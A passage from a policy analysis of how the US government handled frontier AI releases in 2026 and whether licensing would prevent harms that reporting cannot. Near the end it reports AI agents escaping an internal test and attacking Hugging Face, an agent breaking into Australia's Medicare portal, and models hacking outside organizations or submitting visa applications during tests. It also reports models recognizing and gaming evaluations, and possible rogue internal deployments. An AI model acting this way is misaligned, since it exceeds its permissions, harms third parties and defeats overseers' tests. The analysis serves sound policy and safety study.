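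Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would otherwise have no reason to grant it. The bill is only moderate evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already claims. The three BIS opinions are better evidence. An agency can change its interpretation of the law, but doing so in a letter to one company is awkward while the old advice is still on its website.

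A court may still have to decide this question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, which could let a judge dismiss the case without ruling on that argument.

Even read as broadly as possible, export law does not reliably let officials take a model off the domestic market. Anthropic switched its models off for everyone, but a developer that had already checked its customers' citizenship could have kept its American service running.

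### Other powers a president could try

Neither the DPA nor export law covers everything a licensing system would need. The Institute for Law & AI looked at many other statutes for powers to track and license AI hardware, the training of frontier models and their release. It deliberately included long shots, such as the Atomic Energy Act and a treaty law on chemical weapons. These are the more important of the other powers it examined:

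| Power | How it could resemble a license | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A developer must pass a safety evaluation before selling access abroad | Needs a declared emergency with a foreign source, and exempts "informational materials," which might include weights |
| Conditions on federal contracts | A contractor may publish an advanced model only after a review | A company can give up its government contracts |
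| Federal Trade Commission Act | The commission sues over an unsafe release and settles in return for audits | Works case by case, and the commission mainly protects consumers |
| Voluntary agreements under the DPA | Companies adopt shared safety standards and gain protection from antitrust suits | Nobody has to join |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | The president closes or takes over computers in an emergency | No president has used it, and courts might not apply it to AI |

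Contract conditions are probably the most practical of these. The president can set policies for federal purchasing, and courts have generally upheld conditions that have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient procurement. The Institute expected courts to uphold a safety clause in AI contracts. Such a clause could also forbid contractors from doing business with companies that did not follow it. The Institute called that step novel and aggressive but thought it would probably survive in court.

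The Federal Trade Commission has also settled several privacy cases in which companies agreed to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. If courts accepted that releasing a model without reasonable safety testing was an "unfair" practice, the commission could demand tests and audits in similar settlements. But it would have to bring a case against each developer, usually after the model's release.

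The Institute concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. It also thought that presidents should rarely create one for a transformative technology without Congress. It wrote before the Diffusion Rule and the Anthropic letter, which took export law further than any earlier control on AI models. Neither gives much reason to revise its legal conclusion, because neither established a power over training or purely domestic releases.

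A president could still achieve a lot by combining these powers. Leading developers sell to foreign customers, employ foreign researchers and want government contracts, so few of them could avoid every power in the table. But the president could not easily hold them all to one standard, because export controls, contract clauses and consumer protection suits each have their own legal test. A developer that fell outside all three could release its model without anyone's permission.

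### Would a license be a prior restraint on speech?

The remaining objection is constitutional and concerns prior restraints. A prior restraint is a government order or permit requirement that stops speech before it happens, instead of punishing unlawful speech afterward. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because an official can use them to suppress speech the public never sees.

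In the 1990s, software developers challenged export regulations that required a license to publish encryption software. Courts held that source code can be protected expression and struck the regulations down as prior restraints. If BIS required a license to post a model's weights online, an open-weight developer could similarly argue that posting a file is publishing and that the government would be deciding in advance who may publish.

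The reply is that weights are a working part of a machine. Programmers can learn ideas by reading source code, but nobody can read a trillion weights and understand what they express. For this reason, the Institute for Law & AI considers the case for restricting weights stronger than the case for restricting other software. On this view, a license that depends on whether a model can design a pathogen regulates what the model does, much as an aircraft safety rule regulates how planes fly.

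This is a good answer for the weights but a less complete one for a license to offer a chat service. People read what a model writes, so officials who can refuse a license because of its answers have some control over what people read. A license that officials could deny because a model writes working attack code would be much easier to defend than one they could deny because of its answers about an election. The Institute warns that the law on when code counts as speech is unsettled, so neither side can be confident of winning.

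BIS has so far avoided the question by not regulating published information. Courts have readily accepted export controls on secret commercial software, and the Diffusion Rule stayed within that category by exempting open-weight models. A president who wanted to license the release of open weights would have to drop the exception for published information or find a way around it. One possible way around it is a BIS regulation that bars Americans from "supporting" foreign weapons programs in any way. The regulation restricts conduct rather than publication, and some lawyers argue that giving certain users access to a model could count as support.

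The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the president, so a new licensing statute would still face the constitutional problem. But Congress could make a license easier to defend by setting narrow grounds for refusal and a short deadline, and by allowing a quick appeal to a judge. Rozenshtein called for "meaningful standards and a defined process" after the Anthropic letter, which had imposed a license requirement without either.

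## Did the US government begin approving AI models in 2026?

For parts of June and July 2026, the public could not use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI because the Trump administration had objected. Anthropic received a binding letter about exports, while OpenAI received only a request. Ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order with a clause against mandatory licensing. The dispute is therefore over whether these companies needed approval in practice, even though no law openly required it.

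### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic did not release it to the public because attackers could use this skill to break into systems, though defenders could also use it to repair them. The announcement began the process that led to Trump's June order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

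Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for making the test results public. By late May the Commerce Department had announced further agreements, under which CAISI, NIST's testing center, would examine frontier models before deployment. Companies joined voluntarily, and testing a model did not give CAISI the power to block its release.

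The White House planned to extend this arrangement through an executive order, which Trump was due to sign on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review would become de facto licensing, slow American developers and help China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead."

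Others in Trump's coalition wanted stricter rules. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other MAGA-aligned figures had urged him to require testing of advanced models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but took its drawbacks seriously. A leaked draft allowed for a 90-day window before release, and it was unclear whether CAISI had the resources to review every model in that time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had noted that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, CAISI would have had about six models under review at any time with a 90-day review, and about two with a 30-day review.

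Frazier and Rozenshtein were more worried about having no process. Without one, they argued, officials would still seek access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. After a serious AI-enabled attack, the White House would have to improvise under political pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach."

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed a revised order on June 2. It changed the review window to "up to 30 days" and kept the wording of the draft's clause against licensing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a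 "covered frontier model."

The agencies had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework that would let developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use their early access to help secure critical infrastructure

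The order differs from the 2023 one in what it asks of companies and in what officials get to see.

| Question | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to take part? | Yes | No |
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a published compute threshold | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| What does the government receive? | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
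| Can officials use the order to stop a release? | No | No |

Because the 2026 threshold is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model exceeds it, whereas it could calculate this from its own plans under the 2023 threshold. The 2026 threshold also covers only hacking, while the 2023 order's test topics included biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The Congressional Research Service further noted that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might leave out important models, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

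The 30 days in the order come before the first trusted partners receive the model, although some reports described them as a review before public release. The order does not specify how long access is limited to those partners or who decides when the public can use the model.

Suppose Northlight, the imaginary developer, wants to give its next model to a group of banks and hospitals on November 1. In September it asks the government whether the model is covered and learns that it is, so it gives the government access on October 2. Officials find that the model can break into software that runs power grids. They can tell Northlight and suggest safeguards, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. Northlight could also have declined the review without breaking any rule.

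The Commerce Department could still send Northlight an is-informed letter, which could immediately stop it from serving foreign users. The order would not prevent this, because its clause against licensing applies only to the section on frontier models. Under that clause, the section does not "authorize" any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." A separate provision preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Northlight may therefore prefer to hear the government's objections before launch, even if nobody can require it to ask for them.

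### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department used this power on June 12. Its letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The Center for American Progress calls the department's action a "stark contradiction" of the order. The action conflicted with the order's promise of a voluntary approach, but not with the text of the clause, because the department relied on export law.

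Officials feared that foreign adversaries would use Fable, the public version of Mythos, against American companies and infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The letter did not forbid Americans from using either model, although the Congressional Research Service describes the administration as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access."

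Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Anthropic's filters worked. To comply with the letter, Anthropic also had to shut out American customers unless it could tell them apart from foreign ones.

Later disclosures supported part of the government's case. At the end of July, Anthropic reported that some of its newest models had hacked three outside organizations during its own security tests. It blamed a misunderstanding, because it had told the models they had no internet access when they did. By late September it had reported four such cases, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The incidents show that the models could break into real systems. But they happened in Anthropic's tests, not through foreign customers, and they do not show that its filters failed or that a ban on every foreign user was necessary.

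The Commerce Department restored access in two steps. On June 26 it exempted a list of organizations, which could then use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, 18 days after the letter, it withdrew the export license requirement for both models. It is not clear whether the models had to pass any particular test first. A customer's lawsuit against the letter was pending, but the department withdrew the requirement without a court order.

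### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6

Also on June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned to make the model widely available that day. According to its announcement, which the Center for American Progress quotes, OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. Officials asked it to start with a limited preview, and OpenAI told them which partners were taking part.

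Sam Altman announced the change on social media, calling it "bad news" and writing that OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. Twelve days after the preview began, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch," and the broad release followed that month.

For a few days in late June, Anthropic and OpenAI each limited access to their newest model to a group of organizations known to the government. Anthropic was legally required to do this and OpenAI was responding to a request, but the effect on businesses outside those groups was much the same.

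The request to OpenAI went further than the June order. Officials made the request more than a month before the framework was due, and they asked OpenAI to delay the public release after partners already had the model. The order describes government access only before partners receive a model.

The Center for American Progress considers it "certain" that when OpenAI agreed, it had taken note of what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. This is plausible, but OpenAI's announcement mentioned a request and not a threat. OpenAI also had a contract to provide AI for the Defense Department's classified systems, which gave it another reason to stay on good terms with officials, and it may have shared their concerns about hacking. Altman's statement is better evidence of the request's effect than of OpenAI's motive, since it shows that the company would have released GPT-5.6 to the public on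 June 26 if the government had not objected.

### The unpublished August framework

By early August, the administration had drafted an outline of the framework that the June order called for. It invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies to review the draft at a meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. SiliconANGLE reported that the White House had not published how companies would submit their models, how officials would test them, or what might happen based on the results. The framework might also specify which businesses could use a model before its wider release.

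The White House then finalized the framework without publishing it, and several senators wrote to the administration to ask for details. There is a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because publishing them would help developers train a model to pass them and might give attackers ideas. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, which is also secret. The government could withhold the tests and still publish how long a review takes, who makes the decisions and how a company can object.

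The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the framework is voluntary in practice. If it provides only for tests and advice, companies could disregard the results, as they could under the June order. If companies have promised to wait for an answer before they release a model, the framework is much closer to a license. The government would need some authority beyond the June order to legally require companies to wait, but not to obtain a private promise.

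### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred name for AI. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely," according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

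- controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them

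These measures would make the companies accountable mainly to their own boards. The government does not receive the auditors' reports under the four commitments, so the accord is less demanding in this respect than the 2023 order, which required companies to send officials their test results. The companies were also already doing some of what they promised, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026).

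Trump called the accord "morally binding." Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that officials had announced no way to enforce it and described it as a stopgap while Congress was at an impasse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

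Commentators disagreed about whether such promises were enough. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward self-regulation, though one that left questions open. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

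The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on five dates, which Stan listed based on a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
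| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is complying |

The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments. They do not set audit results that a model must achieve before release, so a company could meet all five and still release a model that its auditor had criticized. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding," and the accord remained nonbinding after the December meeting.

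### A new duty to report incidents?

The task force may matter more than the accord, because its leaders have legal powers of their own. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), Trump announced on October 4 that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. The commission, for example, can sue developers under consumer protection law.

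Within days, the task force told AI companies to report any "rogue" behavior by their models and to fix it immediately. The directive followed an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Gold called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

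The new instruction to report incidents brought back a form of notification less than two years after Trump revoked the 2023 order. It covers incidents instead of training plans, so it could alert officials to dangers that companies discover between routine reports. Safety groups had asked BIS for similar reports in 2024. But the task force's power to enforce the instruction is unclear. Neither the June order nor the accord's four commitments include a duty to report incidents, so officials would need another law to punish a company that failed to report one.

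The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for its work, ending around February 12, 2027. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The companies agreed on their December deadlines before the 120 days ended.

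### How officials handled releases after August

Little public evidence shows how the framework has worked since August. In the clearest case of a delayed model, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new one on September 28 over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress and sometimes decided not to train a model at all. Rugaber and colleagues report the halt as OpenAI's own decision and do not mention a government request. The halt is therefore evidence that a developer can hold back a model voluntarily, but not that officials were approving releases.

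It is also unclear whether the models that companies released in November went through the government's review. Officials might have tested them and raised no objection, asked for changes in private, or played no part. A company that received a quick approval would have little reason to announce it, and the unpublished framework may require confidentiality.

The cases from June and July are not enough to establish what became normal. GPT-5.6 came out during an unusual month, when the administration had just restricted Anthropic and the framework was unfinished. Officials may have requested similar delays less visibly in the fall. If they did not, the summer's interventions may have been a response to a sudden advance in hacking ability rather than the start of a permanent system.

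### Was this de facto licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime." In its view, the president could now decide what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. One way to test this claim is to look for four features of an ordinary licensing system: a standard, a power to refuse, a penalty for going ahead without permission, and a way to appeal.

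| Criterion | June order and September accord | Anthropic in June | OpenAI in June and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A classified threshold for review, but no published pass mark | A concern about foreign attackers, but no published test | No published test |
| Power to refuse | None | Yes, for access by foreign persons | None stated |
| Sanction | None | Legal penalties for exporting without a license | None stated, but a possible export restriction |
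| Appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights | A lawsuit was possible | No formal decision to appeal |

The weakest part of the claim is that there is a standard for approval. The NSA's threshold determines which models qualify for review, not which ones are safe enough to release. A model that scores above it might be acceptable with good safeguards. The unpublished framework may contain a pass mark, or officials may have applied one to GPT-5.6, but there is no public evidence of either. Without a known standard, a developer cannot tell what it has to do to get approval.

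In Anthropic's case, officials could deny a license for foreign access, and this was enough to take both models away from Americans as well. Their power over OpenAI is less certain. If OpenAI had ignored the request and launched GPT-5.6 in the United States, the June order would not have let anyone stop it. But most large developers have foreign customers and employees, so a similar letter could have badly disrupted the launch.

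The sanction was therefore a legal penalty for Anthropic and at most an implied threat for OpenAI. That threat still matters because de facto licensing depends on what companies expect officials to do, and after June 12 every developer had to take seriously the possibility of receiving a letter. The threat may have weakened when the Commerce Department withdrew the requirement, especially since the legal basis for such a broad restriction was doubtful. But a developer planning a launch would still have to weigh several weeks of lost sales against the chance of winning in court.

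Neither company had a clear and timely way to appeal. Anthropic could have gone to court, but 18 days is a short time to challenge a national security decision, and a customer's lawsuit had not ended the restriction by the time the department lifted it. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because courts normally review orders or denied applications, and OpenAI had agreed to a request. The June order also creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, so a company could not use it to demand a decision within 30 days.

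The administration's treatment of Anthropic thus met the criteria for a power to refuse and a sanction, but only through export law. Its treatment of OpenAI did not clearly meet any of the four criteria. Yet the GPT-5.6 case fits the simpler definition of de facto licensing better than anything else that year, because OpenAI waited for the government's consent although no law openly required it to.

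The think tank wrote that the administration had moved to "individually approving the release of the latest AI models." That claim is persuasive for those weeks but goes too far as a description of a settled system. The public record contains one such approval, for GPT-5.6, and one restriction that officials imposed and then withdrew, and neither shows that every frontier developer now has to wait for approval. The lack of a standard or an appeal did not make the interventions less serious, because it made decisions harder for companies to predict or contest than they would be under a well-designed license, and made it easier for officials to favor some companies.

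Several facts that could settle the matter remain secret:

- the NSA's test and the threshold for a covered frontier model
- the text of the August framework, including any promise by companies to wait
- what officials learned about GPT-5.6 between June 26 and July 8, and why they then approved a broad launch
- which models have gone through a review since August, and whether officials asked for any delays or changes

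The last item is probably the most informative, and the government could disclose it without revealing how its tests work. A list showing that developers often declined review and released their models without trouble would support the administration's description of the review as voluntary. If every leading developer took part and none released a model before officials agreed, the case for calling the system de facto licensing would be much stronger.

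## Would licensing prevent harms that reporting cannot?

Northlight, the imaginary developer, could release a model that had helped beginners with a step in producing a pathogen before officials received the test results. Under a licensing law, it would have had to wait for their permission. The safety case for such a law rests on four premises:

- Some harms from AI would be too large, or too hard to reverse, for courts to repair afterward.
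- Companies do not bear the full cost of those harms, so they take more risk than the public would accept.
- Testers can detect dangerous abilities before release.
- A regulator can understand what the tests show and act on it in time.

If all four premises are true, a regulator that can refuse permission will prevent some harms that a regulator limited to receiving reports cannot. The premises about harm and cost are fairly strong, but those about testing and competence are weaker. Licensing depends on the weaker premises more than reporting does, because an official's mistake in a licensing decision can delay a safe model, while misreading a report does not.

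### Why not punish companies afterward?

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), RAND Corporation analyst Gregory Smith attributed support for licensing to a worry that some advanced AI could cause severe harm. Liability (the duty to pay for damage) can compensate people for a data breach, but it comes too late for a harm as severe as a pandemic, which a court cannot undo.

A company's limited assets add to the problem. Suppose Northlight is worth $50 billion and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but Northlight cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. If an early release would earn it $2 billion, Northlight would expect to profit, even though others would bear most of the expected damage. Sending BIS a report does not change that incentive.

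A fine has the same upper limit and is usually far lower in practice. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that rich technology firms often treat fines as a budget item, whereas a drugmaker that cannot sell anything without approval has a strong reason to comply.

Critics can answer that companies also have reputations to protect, that some already hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and that the largest harms are still forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof.

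The companies' leaders have weakened the argument from reputation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company that pauses by itself may lose its place to a less careful rival. A shared rule removes that risk, at least among the companies it covers.

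Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced the evidence dilemma himself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he explained that he had favored transparency rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and he feared that stricter laws would produce paperwork and miss the real dangers. He now considered the risks clear enough for binding rules, and his main example was Mythos's ability to find software flaws.

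Amodei wanted to require that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which goes further because it has to approve an aircraft's design.

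*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes requiring separate licenses to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, run a large data center, and build applications on a licensed model. An applicant for the training license would have to explain how it would shut down a system that became too dangerous. The regulator could also order shutdowns and delete a company's systems if the company broke certain bans, which would apply to models of any size. One ban covers AI systems that improve other AI systems. This would be drastic because, according to Amodei, AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies.

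### What drug approval requires, and where AI fits badly

Many supporters of licensing point to the FDA's review of new drugs. Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell examine this comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may continue.

Licensing combines required testing with the regulator's power to veto a product, and each strengthens the other. The regulator usually wants more proof than the company would, so the company tests more. Most of the company's costs come from this testing rather than from the regulator's decision. Drugmakers also earn more from new products than from old ones, so a company that expects to apply again has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator even when its current products are profitable. The 2023 executive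 order called for reports of test results but included no veto, so it created much weaker incentives.

The FDA's system also relies on conditions that took decades to develop, and frontier AI meets few of them.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that its developer and customers keep changing |
| Known ways to measure the risks | Standard measures for liver damage and many other side effects | No standard measures for many harms, some of which nobody has imagined |
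| Tests that outsiders can observe | Drugs in human trials have a registered status, and clinics and hospitals take part | Companies do much of the testing themselves and document it unevenly |
| Development that is hard to hide | Doctors and insurers would notice an unapproved drug | Data centers can notice a huge training run, but not every later change |
| Little danger before sale | A failed drug sits on a shelf | Thieves can take the weights |

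Licensing is difficult in practice because it is hard to define the product being licensed. Suppose officials approve Northlight's model in November. In December Northlight connects it to a tool that runs code, and in January a bank trains it further on its own data. Either change could give the model new abilities. Requiring a new license for every such change would give reviewers far too much to read, but requiring none would leave the approval covering a product that customers no longer use. ControlAI's application license addresses this by automatically approving changes that do not significantly raise a model's abilities, though someone still has to test the model again to find out whether a change did so.

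Unknown risks are harder to deal with. Reviewers of a new drug know that it may damage the liver, how to measure the damage and roughly how much it harms a patient. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the bank stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices because their designers had not imagined one.

Amodei reports the same problem at Anthropic. In his experience, a fixed list of safety requirements can lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter little, while some of the largest risks are not on the list. Congress cannot amend a statute as easily as Anthropic can revise its own policy, so a licensing law would do better to name the harms it covers and leave the tests to an agency that can update them.

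The FDA continues to oversee drugs after approval, since side effects may appear only after millions of people take a drug. It can demand further studies, change the label or remove the drug from the market. But this oversight works less well than its reputation suggests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. An AI agency would likewise be tempted to settle for such promises once a product is on sale.

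Supporters have replies to these objections. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes approval in several stages, so that regulators follow a model throughout its development and are less likely to discover a new risk after release. *Certified Safe* (2024) also favors approval, but lists steps governments should take before applying it to frontier models.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out requiring approval for AI. They note that the FDA's powers grew slowly. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market but did not let it keep new drugs off the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Regulators and scientists learned from the lighter rules how to apply the stricter ones.

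This history supports starting with reports, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by experience works badly if society cannot easily recover from the first serious failure. This history also spans more than half a century, while AI developers now release new models every few months.

### Can tests support a decision to pass or fail a model?

Smith wrote in early 2024 that the science of testing AI models was "very much in its infancy." Both testing and the models have improved since then, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only because it has detected a test could pass a licensing test and cause harm afterward.

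Developers are trying to measure this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares how often a model mentions being in a test during actual tests and during ordinary use. For Beam the rates were similar, except in tests of whether users could trick it into breaking its rules. The report cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test.

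A more promising method is to make the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured in three ways how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognized an evaluation. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within 2.6 times the rates in actual use, much closer than in traditional tests. This is progress in predicting everyday behavior, but it helps less with a rare, determined attacker, whose requests may not resemble anything in a simulation of ordinary use.

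Even a perfectly realistic test cannot rule out rare harmful responses. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get help with a weapon from Northlight's model, and every attempt fails. They can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. But if people make a million attempts after the release, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 successes. The calculation also assumes that those people are no more skilled than the testers. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It argues that a clean result is weak evidence unless the testers can justify how they chose their cases and how often they expect such cases to arise.

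A single serious failure is much more informative than a passed test. If one tester gets working instructions for a pathogen, officials can conclude that the safeguards are inadequate without knowing exactly how often they fail. Current tests are therefore better grounds for refusing a model than for approving one.

Tests can sometimes give officials the evidence of danger they need to block a model, but tests alone can seldom give a company the evidence of safety it needs to get a license. People who fear a catastrophe may consider this a good reason to make the company prove safety, since otherwise the public bears the risk of whatever the tests missed. But an agency that demanded proof of safety could approve few models, and one that accepted weak evidence would give the public false confidence.

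In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards. A licensing agency would have received the same inconclusive results. Refusing every uncertain case would have held back several new models that year. If the agency had instead approved models with safeguards, it might have done little more than improve those safeguards, though that could have helped considerably.

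An agency can allow a gradual or restricted release instead of approving or refusing a full one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses such releases, as well as safety cases, in which a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case can combine test results with evidence about security, monitoring and who will have access. Reviewers then judge the whole argument instead of a single score. This approach suits AI better than a numerical pass mark, but it gives officials more discretion and makes their decisions harder to predict.

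### Could a regulator act in time?

Even good tests are of little use if nobody in the government can interpret the results. Smith noted that machine learning expertise was concentrated in companies and universities. He thought speed was perhaps the most important quality in an AI regulator, and suggested that the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency could run licensing. The Energy Department has national laboratories with supercomputers and already handles nuclear secrets.

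Close supervision can take many people. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Far fewer companies build frontier models than run banks, so an AI agency would need a much smaller staff. But it would have to compete for them with some of the best-paying employers in the country.

In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks predicts "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval," which he thinks would handicap the United States against China. (The DMV issues driver's licenses and is known for long waits.) Queues are a real risk, especially if a compute threshold covers many harmless models, but they depend partly on staffing and scope, which Congress can control. The answer to Sacks's point about China depends on what the delay prevents, and Sacks and Amodei disagree about that more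 than about how long the delay would be.

Amodei would let the government authorize private evaluators, which could add capacity faster than hiring civil servants. He also wants safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a similar proposal from OpenAI and found that most of what such a system needs does not exist yet, including defined thresholds and institutions to carry out the assessments. Passing a licensing law would not immediately create them.

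### Harms that arise before release

A license required only at release would come too late to prevent some harms. Smith warned that thieves could steal a model from a poorly protected data center while its developer was still training it. He therefore considered licensing data centers and training runs as well as releases, as Microsoft had proposed in 2023.

Companies also use new models internally, often before the public can. In the spring of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," in which agents keep running without people's knowledge. METR did not find that this would lead to disaster, but such a deployment could start before a model is released.

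*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests extending oversight to this period in stages. Companies would first tell the government about planned training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually need approval for particular runs, as operators do for rocket launches. Officials could judge the data center's security, the limits on what the model can access, and the plan for monitoring it, although they could not yet test the model itself.

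### What would have changed the incidents of 2026?

The 2026 incidents at OpenAI are a useful test of licensing because the company would have been among the first to need a license. In July, its agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone directing the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers had noticed unauthorized network traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

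The other case began on June 19, when an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government presented to parliament:

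- **June 19:** The agent breaks into the portal.
- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI has found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails an address that the responsible agency uses for security tips from the public.
- **September 11:** Agency staff notice the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15:** The agency confirms the flaw in its portal.
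- **September 19:** The prime minister's office has heard about the breach by now, nine days after the email.

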